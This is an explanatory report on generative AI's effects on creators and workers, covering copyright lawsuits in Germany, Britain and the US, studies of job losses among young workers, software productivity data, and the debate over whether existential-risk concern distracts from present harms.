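European courts have paid more attention to what a trained model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular songs. ChatGPT would produce them almost word for word if a user asked for them by title, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that storing lyrics as probabilities in a model's parameters still counts as reproduction.

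European law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the judges applied it to temporary analysis but not to lasting copies in a model. They also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports the company's objection that its models learn statistical relationships and hold no copies that anyone could simply retrieve.

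A week before the Munich ruling, a judge in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The photo agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of taking 12 million of its images to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying Getty's images, but its witnesses testified that all the training was done on servers outside the United Kingdom, and Getty dropped its claim about training. Getty also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*.

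The court still had to decide whether the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith ruled that it was not, because Stable Diffusion doesn't "store or reproduce" any of the works. Getty won only a narrow point about trademarks, because some generated images showed its watermark. Getty took the copyright ruling to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Even a win there would not settle whether training inside the United Kingdom is lawful.

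The two courts reached different results partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show its lyrics coming out of the model, while Getty had dropped its claim about outputs before the judge ruled. In July 2026 the Munich court went further in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union, reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still reproduces the song. Because the training had taken place in the United States, the judges applied American fair use law, but they still ruled against Suno, finding that it had bypassed YouTube's restrictions on downloading.

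### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan now handles the suit with about a dozen similar ones. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial, and he had not ruled by mid-November. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers claim that the case involves 10.8 million of their works.

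OpenAI argues that copying is rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 such outputs. The figure comes from one side's expert and excludes answers that replace an article without repeating its wording. The publishers argue that neither training nor retrieval is fair use.

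Internal messages and testimony from the companies support the publishers' claim that AI products compete with them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbot conversations had replaced some visits to original sources. Some lawyers told Digiday that this evidence destroys the fair use defense, while others thought it damaging but not decisive. The evidence is probably stronger on retrieval and outputs than on training, because a product can keep readers from visiting a website whether or not its model learned from that site.

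The US Justice Department supports OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright case, arguing in a filing that the creative possibilities and public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Boston 25 News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). The Times answered that AI and creators can both thrive if AI companies pay fairly.

### What the owners have lost

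Some of the clearest figures on news traffic come from the same lawsuit. Microsoft compared how often people clicked through to the New York Times and Daily News websites from its search engine, Bing, and its chatbot, Copilot, and found that the rate was 83% to 93% lower on Copilot. But people may ask a chatbot different questions, and the comparison doesn't show how many Copilot users would otherwise have searched on Bing. It also measures clicks rather than income.

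The Pew Research Center found a smaller difference on Google when it tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of questions, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap.

In a study published in 2024, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on a large online job platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. In writing-related occupations, freelancers' monthly jobs fell by about 2% and their monthly earnings by about 5%, relative to freelancers in occupations less exposed to AI. They found similar effects on visual work after image generators appeared, and a strong record of past work gave no protection. The study covers one platform and only the first months after each release, when the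 tools were much weaker than today's.

Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied an online marketplace for stock images that had begun to accept AI-made pictures. The total number of images for sale rose steeply, while the number made by people fell. Buyers had more choice, but human artists faced far more competition. This resembles the market dilution that Chhabria described for books.

Surveys suggest larger losses but are less reliable. Britain's Society of Authors surveyed about 800 people in early 2024, and 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and the society campaigns on their behalf.

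The most dramatic numbers are projections. CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, commissioned a 2024 study that put 24% of music creators' income and 21% of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028. The figures depend on assumptions about how quickly AI content will replace human work. The National Newspaper Association (2026) warns that local reporting will be the first loss if courts accept OpenAI's defense, but does not estimate how large that loss would be.

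No study here isolates the effect of unlicensed training. An image generator trained entirely on licensed photographs would still compete with illustrators. If courts required licenses, owners would receive some money, but an illustrator whose clients now use software would not get the clients back. Her license fee might also be much smaller than her lost income.

### Scarce text and the price of a license

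A market for licenses already exists. David Buttle, founder of a publishers' licensing coalition, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers. The price a developer will pay depends on how much the material improves a model and what substitutes are available. One more archive added little when free public text was plentiful, but as developers approach the limits of that supply, an archive their competitors don't have becomes more valuable.

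Even so, any single owner's share is small. If the publishers' 10.8 million works average 1,000 tokens each and a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, the works make up about 0.07% of the total. Under the refitted scaling law, leaving them out would raise the part of the error that comes from limited text by less than 0.03%. This calculation treats all text as equally useful, but edited news is probably more useful than average for questions about current events. Owners can also bargain together, as GEMA's members do, and a developer can manage without one newspaper much more easily than without all of them.

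Scarcity raises license fees only if developers have to pay. If training is fair use, owners can still charge for access by keeping their archives offline or behind a paywall, and the dispute shifts to how developers obtained the material. Such disputes have already begun over Anthropic's pirate library, Meta's use of BitTorrent and Suno's downloads from YouTube. Lawyers for the Times also quote a message in which an OpenAI researcher described a "hack" to get around the paper's paywall.

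The Justice Department worries that license costs would keep small companies out. An opinion piece, HeadTopics' *Americans don’t have to choose between our AI future and ripping off*, replies that some startups prefer licenses because they make access more reliable and reduce legal risk. The burden depends mostly on the price. Anthropic agreed to pay $3,000 a work for pirated books. At that price, 10.8 million articles would cost $32 billion. At a dollar each, they would cost less than $11 million, which a large company could easily afford.

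Limits to scaling could therefore worsen this conflict, because developers would want the remaining text more and owners would have more reason to withhold it. Chatbots may add to the scarcity. Hecht warned of a "doom loop" that would damage both the web and Microsoft's own models, and found it unusual for a product to threaten the finances of its essential suppliers. But reinforcement learning on mathematics and code doesn't require text such as novels, and machine-generated text may replace some human writing. If those methods keep working, most authors will lose bargaining power. News publishers are in a better position because models can't learn about new events from old text.

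### If models stopped improving today

Most of the harm would continue if AI stopped improving. Existing models can already write advertising copy, illustrate articles and summarize the news, and freelancers could lose more work as more clients adopt them. People who get their news from Copilot would have no new reason to visit the newspapers' websites. Developers would have less need to copy works for training, but they would keep the models they have trained and would still need new articles every day for retrieval.

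A halt could also cost some owners money. A developer that trains no new models has little reason to license an author's next book, so authors might be left with only their claims over past copying. News publishers could still sell access for retrieval. But owners would avoid the extra competition from better models. Turley expected OpenAI's products to become "more and more substitutive as they get better".

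## What has generative AI done to jobs?

American payroll records up to June 2026 show no widespread job losses from AI, but they show a growing shortage of jobs for people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Economists disagree about how much of that shortage AI has caused, and some blame remote work instead.

### How economists measure exposure

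Nobody keeps an official record of jobs lost to AI, so most studies begin by estimating each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Researchers start with O\*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. The most widely used index comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who used a language model to rate whether generative AI could at least halve the time each task takes. As Lambert and Schindler explain in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), an occupation's exposure depends on the share of its tasks that meet this threshold. Software developers and management consultants score high, while electricians and janitors score low.

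A high score doesn't mean that AI will replace the worker. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return, her firm may employ fewer accountants or take on more clients. The score also doesn't reflect whether anyone in the occupation uses AI, and it stays the same when models improve.

The Anthropic Economic Index measures use instead. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by task and estimates how often people have Claude do the task for them and how often they have it help. This is closer to what happens at work, but it covers only one company's product.

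### The gap for young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the ADP data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell about 19% relative to the others. In the data up to July 2025, the relative fall was 15%.

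The 19% is a gap between more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed ones. A graduate who gives up on programming and takes a warehouse job widens the gap twice, by shrinking the more exposed group and enlarging the less exposed one. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25, the more exposed occupations lost about six and the less exposed ones gained about four. Total employment in the age group therefore fell by only 2%, though it grew in every older group.

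Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which is evidence that a general slump in those occupations is not the cause. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Base pay hardly changed, though the records omit bonuses and shares.

The losses were also concentrated in jobs where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment did not fall in the same way in jobs where people mostly use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why beginners are affected first.

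The paper doesn't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and it tests several other explanations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018.

| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Shortfall in employment growth, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 |
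| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

The last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a shortfall of 19 points to an advantage of 3. Allowing for education changes the estimate most. If AI replaces what people learn at college, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better figure. The better figure is 9 if graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

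The pandemic also complicates the trend. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell 30. By November 2022, the fall had roughly reversed the earlier rise, and the remaining 17 points came afterward.

Large firms are overrepresented among ADP's clients, so the size of the gap in its data may not hold nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, where it was indistinguishable from zero. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster than others in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of this. The evidence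 that the gap exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its national size.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI could speed up are also jobs that people can do from home. Across 683 occupations, Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to generative AI and exposure to remote work, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. A study that measures only one kind of exposure could easily attribute the other's effects to it.

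Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder remotely. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18% more feedback. If remote beginners take more of their senior colleagues' time and become useful more slowly, employers have reason to hire experienced workers instead.

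Lambert and Schindler use 243 million records of new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires for an increase of two standard deviations. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They also find less junior hiring at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. By 2025, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior relative to carpenters, who rarely work from home.

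Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure reduces the gap in the payroll data only from 18 points to 15. They also find slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can, AI exposure still predicts a fall in the junior share of hires.

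The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the data. Résumé sites cover only people who post their careers online, and the company that supplies those records infers seniority from job titles and work history. The payroll study uses age instead, so it counts a 24-year-old manager as junior and a 40-year-old trainee as experienced. Neither study had data on how much AI each employer used.

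The timing fits neither remote work nor AI well. Remote work spread in 2020, but the junior share of hires fell most clearly from late 2022. That is very early for AI to be the cause, since few companies could have reorganized around ChatGPT within months. In a February follow-up, the Stanford team allowed that AI may not have had meaningful effects until 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). If so, something else opened the gap, though AI may have widened it since.

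If remote work is the main cause, employers can redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls this "a much more manageable problem" than displacement by AI. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects from AI. Their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

### Studies that find little or no effect

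For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about their use of AI and linked the answers to official monthly records up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers reported being more productive. But the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, with estimates precise enough to exclude effects larger than 2%. They found that employers had reorganized tasks instead. An earlier paper on the same data, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, gives the same result for early-career jobs, heavy users and workplaces that had invested substantially.

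An American study found the opposite pattern from the payroll data. The financial company Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs examined AI spending and staff numbers at more than 21,000 firms from early 2021 to early 2026. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the firms spending most on AI had 12% more entry-level staff two years after they adopted it. This doesn't show that AI created those jobs, because a fast-growing company can afford both more software and more graduates. But it is evidence against the idea that heavy users of AI have generally stopped hiring beginners.

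Some also use general unemployment figures to argue against the AI explanation, but less successfully. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market, because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even in occupations where few workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* is more convincing. It points out that graduates' advantage in finding work had been shrinking since the 2010s, so AI can't be responsible for the whole decline.

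### Young workers and whole economies

A serious problem for beginners can be almost invisible in totals for the whole economy. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in young workers' jobs in those occupations removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. AI could therefore have hurt young programmers without causing general job losses.

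This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the Danish results, since they include early-career jobs. Timing doesn't fully explain them either, because the Danish records run to 2024 and the American payroll gap was already large by then. The comparison group may matter more. The Danish study compares people and workplaces according to their use of AI. If every employer hires fewer beginners because it expects AI to do their work soon, this kind of comparison won't detect the change. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations would detect it, but would also pick up anything else that happened to office work. Denmark and the United States may also have had different experiences.

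### More code, but not much more software

Employment has changed little, which may seem surprising if AI makes workers much more productive. The best data on why comes from software development, because programmers leave a record of every stage of their work.

In June 2025 the head of technology at a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 pull requests to 44, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

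AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so most other companies should expect smaller gains.

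The extra code created more work for reviewers. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But the number of pull requests doesn't measure whether the new code was useful.

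In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software development through to the finished product. Using data on more than 100,000 people, they matched developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

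| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean not at all. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what 0.25 implies:

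Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, X is the code that AI helps to produce, and H is the human work of checking and releasing it. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling X raises Y by only 21%, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because H stays the same.

Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps appeared faster in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, for which demand may be stronger.

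How a productivity gain affects employment depends on demand. If each developer releases 30% more software and customers want only 10% more, a company needs about 15% fewer developers. If customers want 40% more, it needs about 8% more developers.

### If models stopped improving today

Some effects on jobs would continue even without new AI tools, because existing ones could still spread. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America. That figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so it doesn't show how many people work at firms that use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite more recent research finding that close to half of American workers use AI, which leaves many who could still start.

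Firms that already use AI might also get more from it. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they gained experience, but the researchers could not separate the effect of experience from that of new models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains grew with each generation of tools and followed the timing of major model releases. This suggests that a halt would remove an important source of growth.

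The damage to young people would not disappear either. Someone who misses a first job in her field may earn less for years, and a company that trains few beginners now will have fewer experienced workers to promote later.

Unlike some other harms, mass unemployment depends on abilities that AI doesn't yet have. A fraudster can profit if one in a thousand fake messages succeeds, and a model trained on a novelist's books can compete with her despite frequent mistakes. But an employer who wants to eliminate a job needs AI to do nearly all of it reliably, including the parts hardest to automate. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. In the formula above, finished output stays below its ceiling of 26% until AI can also supply H, the checking and deciding. Once it can, the ceiling disappears, along with much of the reason to employ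 the person who did that work. Job losses could therefore stay small through years of improvement and then grow quickly.

For this reason, someone who expects AI to plateau should also expect less unemployment from it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that mass unemployment has a 30% chance if AI improves rapidly and a 3% chance if it doesn't. A person who thinks rapid improvement is 50% likely should then put the overall chance of mass unemployment at 16.5%. If she lowers her estimate of rapid improvement to 10%, the overall chance falls to 5.7%. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, but he was assuming the kind of progress that people who expect a plateau reject. They can't consistently rely on his forecast while dismissing forecasts of superintelligence.

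Employers need time to reorganize around a new technology, as factory owners did with electricity, so today's models may eventually replace more people than they do now. This is a good reason not to lower forecasts of job losses to zero. But it supports concern about particular occupations and beginners more than a forecast of mass unemployment, because reorganization can't remove work that only a person can do. People who expect rapid progress should not find the small effects so far very reassuring, because those effects come from models that still need people to check their work.

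## Do the two concerns compete for attention, money and law?

Step 4 of the argument assumes that work on existential risk takes something away from work on present harms. Many critics say it does. The evidence on public worry mostly contradicts this, and the evidence on money is limited. Lawmakers have acted on both concerns, but some rules that might reduce existential risk could make present harms worse.

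### The case for the distraction claim

The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or law away from present harms. In Scientific American, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper with Bender and Timnit Gebru, told Reuters in 2023 that ignoring such harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

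In a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*, four AI researchers gave the fullest account of how the distraction might work. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also work poorly for other problems. For example, a researcher who has to fill in a questionnaire about extinction may spend less time checking whether her model is biased.

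Richards and colleagues also think that putting existential risk first can weaken work on known harms, while work on known harms makes catastrophe less likely too. For example, teaching people to resist manipulation by AI helps against both scammers who use AI and a superintelligence. They would still fund some research on extinction from AI, but would not rank that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

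El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls existential risk an "ideological distraction" from the growing power of a few technology companies. He says the focus on it directs money and attention to rules for systems that don't exist, helps large companies escape other regulation by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He doesn't measure any of these effects, and his table of observable harms includes a forecast that 300 million jobs are "at risk".

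If attention has moved to existential risk, whether that is a mistake depends on how large the danger is. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by AI extremely unlikely and compare it to an asteroid strike, a risk on which governments spend little. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would say the attention is overdue. The two sides could therefore agree on where attention and money have gone and still disagree about whether existential risk is a distraction.

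### Public worry

The best test of the claim about public attention is a set of three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

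Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was as follows.

| What participants rated about present harms | Experiment | Change in rating | P-value after correction |
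| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
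| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that chance alone does not explain a result. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Only one result in the table looks like distraction. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The uncorrected p-values from June suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for either likelihood or impact. So reading the headlines once may have distracted people slightly, but the data make a large effect unlikely.

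The experiments can't show what happens after years of such headlines. The control group had also lived through the wave of coverage in 2023, so any lasting distraction could already have affected everyone in the study. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Fabrizio Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That may be right, but participants could give every danger a high rating. They didn't have to choose between dangers, as a legislature does when it lacks time to debate every bill.

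Search data cover a longer period. In late 2023 an AI governance researcher used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 related topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with slightly more interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It was also associated with less interest in copyright, though searches about copyright still rose strongly after the spring of 2023. These estimates are weak evidence on their own because the method makes the unlikely assumption that nothing else drives both kinds of search.

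People may worry about something without being willing to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or do something similar. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average.

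Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. Unlike the ratings in the earlier experiments, this test made people choose, but it measures only what they say would move them. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and a single message can affect a theme's result, as when an unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health.

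If public energy is limited, present harms seem more likely to attract it. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of a 16-year-old's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. They want stronger protection against catastrophe but advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, because fear of extinction has not produced a mass movement.

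That advice may already be out of date. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives, and his post had more than 25 million views within days, according to Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, though it is much easier to agree with that than to give up time to prevent it.

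### Officials, experts and journalists

Critics often worry more about where influential people direct their attention. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 gives this worry some support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organizers replied that national governments and existing international bodies could handle present harms better, while a summit should concentrate on dangers that cross borders. This is a reasonable way to plan a summit, but it leaves present harms unaddressed unless those other bodies act.

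President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, is some evidence that the two concerns need not compete. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that putting hypothetical harms first would shift resources and lawmakers' attention, but she welcomed the order as comprehensive.

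In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the 2023 call for a pause for misdescribing the dangers. Two years later, responding to Hoes and Gilardi's results, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong to fear that attention to existential risk would distract from present harms, and that he had thought so for more than a year. He believed the fear had not come true for either individuals' opinions or advocacy groups' influence on policy. In his view, advocates of the two concerns were reluctant to cooperate but had often benefited from each other's work, and his first example was the executive order.

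Some of the critics' allies had never accepted that they had to choose between present harms and future risks. In June 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared a statement against AI harms that Gebru had also signed. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Nelson cited a working group's view that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

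The two concerns may, however, compete for journalists' attention. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that interviewers in September 2026 treated AI company staff as natural authorities on extinction, while critics had to speak as "sceptics". Bender objected to how journalists decided who counted as an expert in that month's coverage. Neither source counts airtime or articles, but the complaint is plausible. A broadcaster who wants one guest on AI has to choose, and the resignation of someone who fears for humanity is easier to turn into news than another year of biased hiring software.

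### Money

Grants to some of the best-known organizations working on present harms grew after existential risk became news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. But foundations take months to approve grants, so these figures would not show a later decline. Nobody knows how much the foundations would have given if existential risk had never become news.

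More recent sums are announcements and guesses, which makes them hard to compare:

- In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. The foundations published this figure themselves, and it is a promise rather than a count of money spent.
- Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. This was one call for proposals, not its whole budget.
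- In September 2026 Gary Marcus guessed that "doomers" had received "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars by now". Science and Culture Today quotes him without any list of grants.

If Marcus's figure of $1 billion were right and donors had given it over ten years, they would have given about $100 million a year, the same as Humanity AI's planned rate. The comparison is rough because his total may include research that also helps with present harms, such as work on stopping chatbots from deceiving people. The comparison also leaves out the AI companies' own safety teams and government institutes. No public count appears to cover both concerns using the same definitions.

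Whether the two concerns compete for money depends mostly on where each dollar would otherwise have gone. The Ford Foundation has long funded work on civil rights and inequality, while Open Philanthropy has funded work on pandemics, global health and farm animals. If Open Philanthropy had never taken up AI safety, the money it spent there would probably have gone to its other causes rather than to organizations that fight biased hiring software. Competition is more likely inside a university or government agency with a single budget for AI research, or over talented programmers, who can each take only one job.

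Both sums are also tiny compared with the industry's spending. Humanity AI's $500 million is a thousandth of the $500 billion that cloud companies were committing to AI hardware. Advocates for either concern would gain far more from a small levy on that spending than from taking all of the other side's grants.

### Laws that cover both

Lawmakers have repeatedly dealt with both concerns, sometimes in a single law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, sets duties for systems used in hiring and lending, and requires labels on deepfakes. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents, and the official code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. Some of the act's duties have yet to take effect, so it is better evidence of legislators'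 attention than of results.

California passed separate laws on the two concerns within about two weeks of each other in autumn 2025. One requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The other requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. The main AI law Congress passed in 2025, the Take It Down Act, dealt with a present harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Congress passed no comparable law on existential risk.

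This pattern would be strange if fear of extinction were crowding present harms out of the law. It doesn't rule out competition, since legislators might otherwise have done even more about present harms. But many proposals on both concerns have failed because their opponents didn't want any new rules for AI. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its provisions on both bias and dangerous models.

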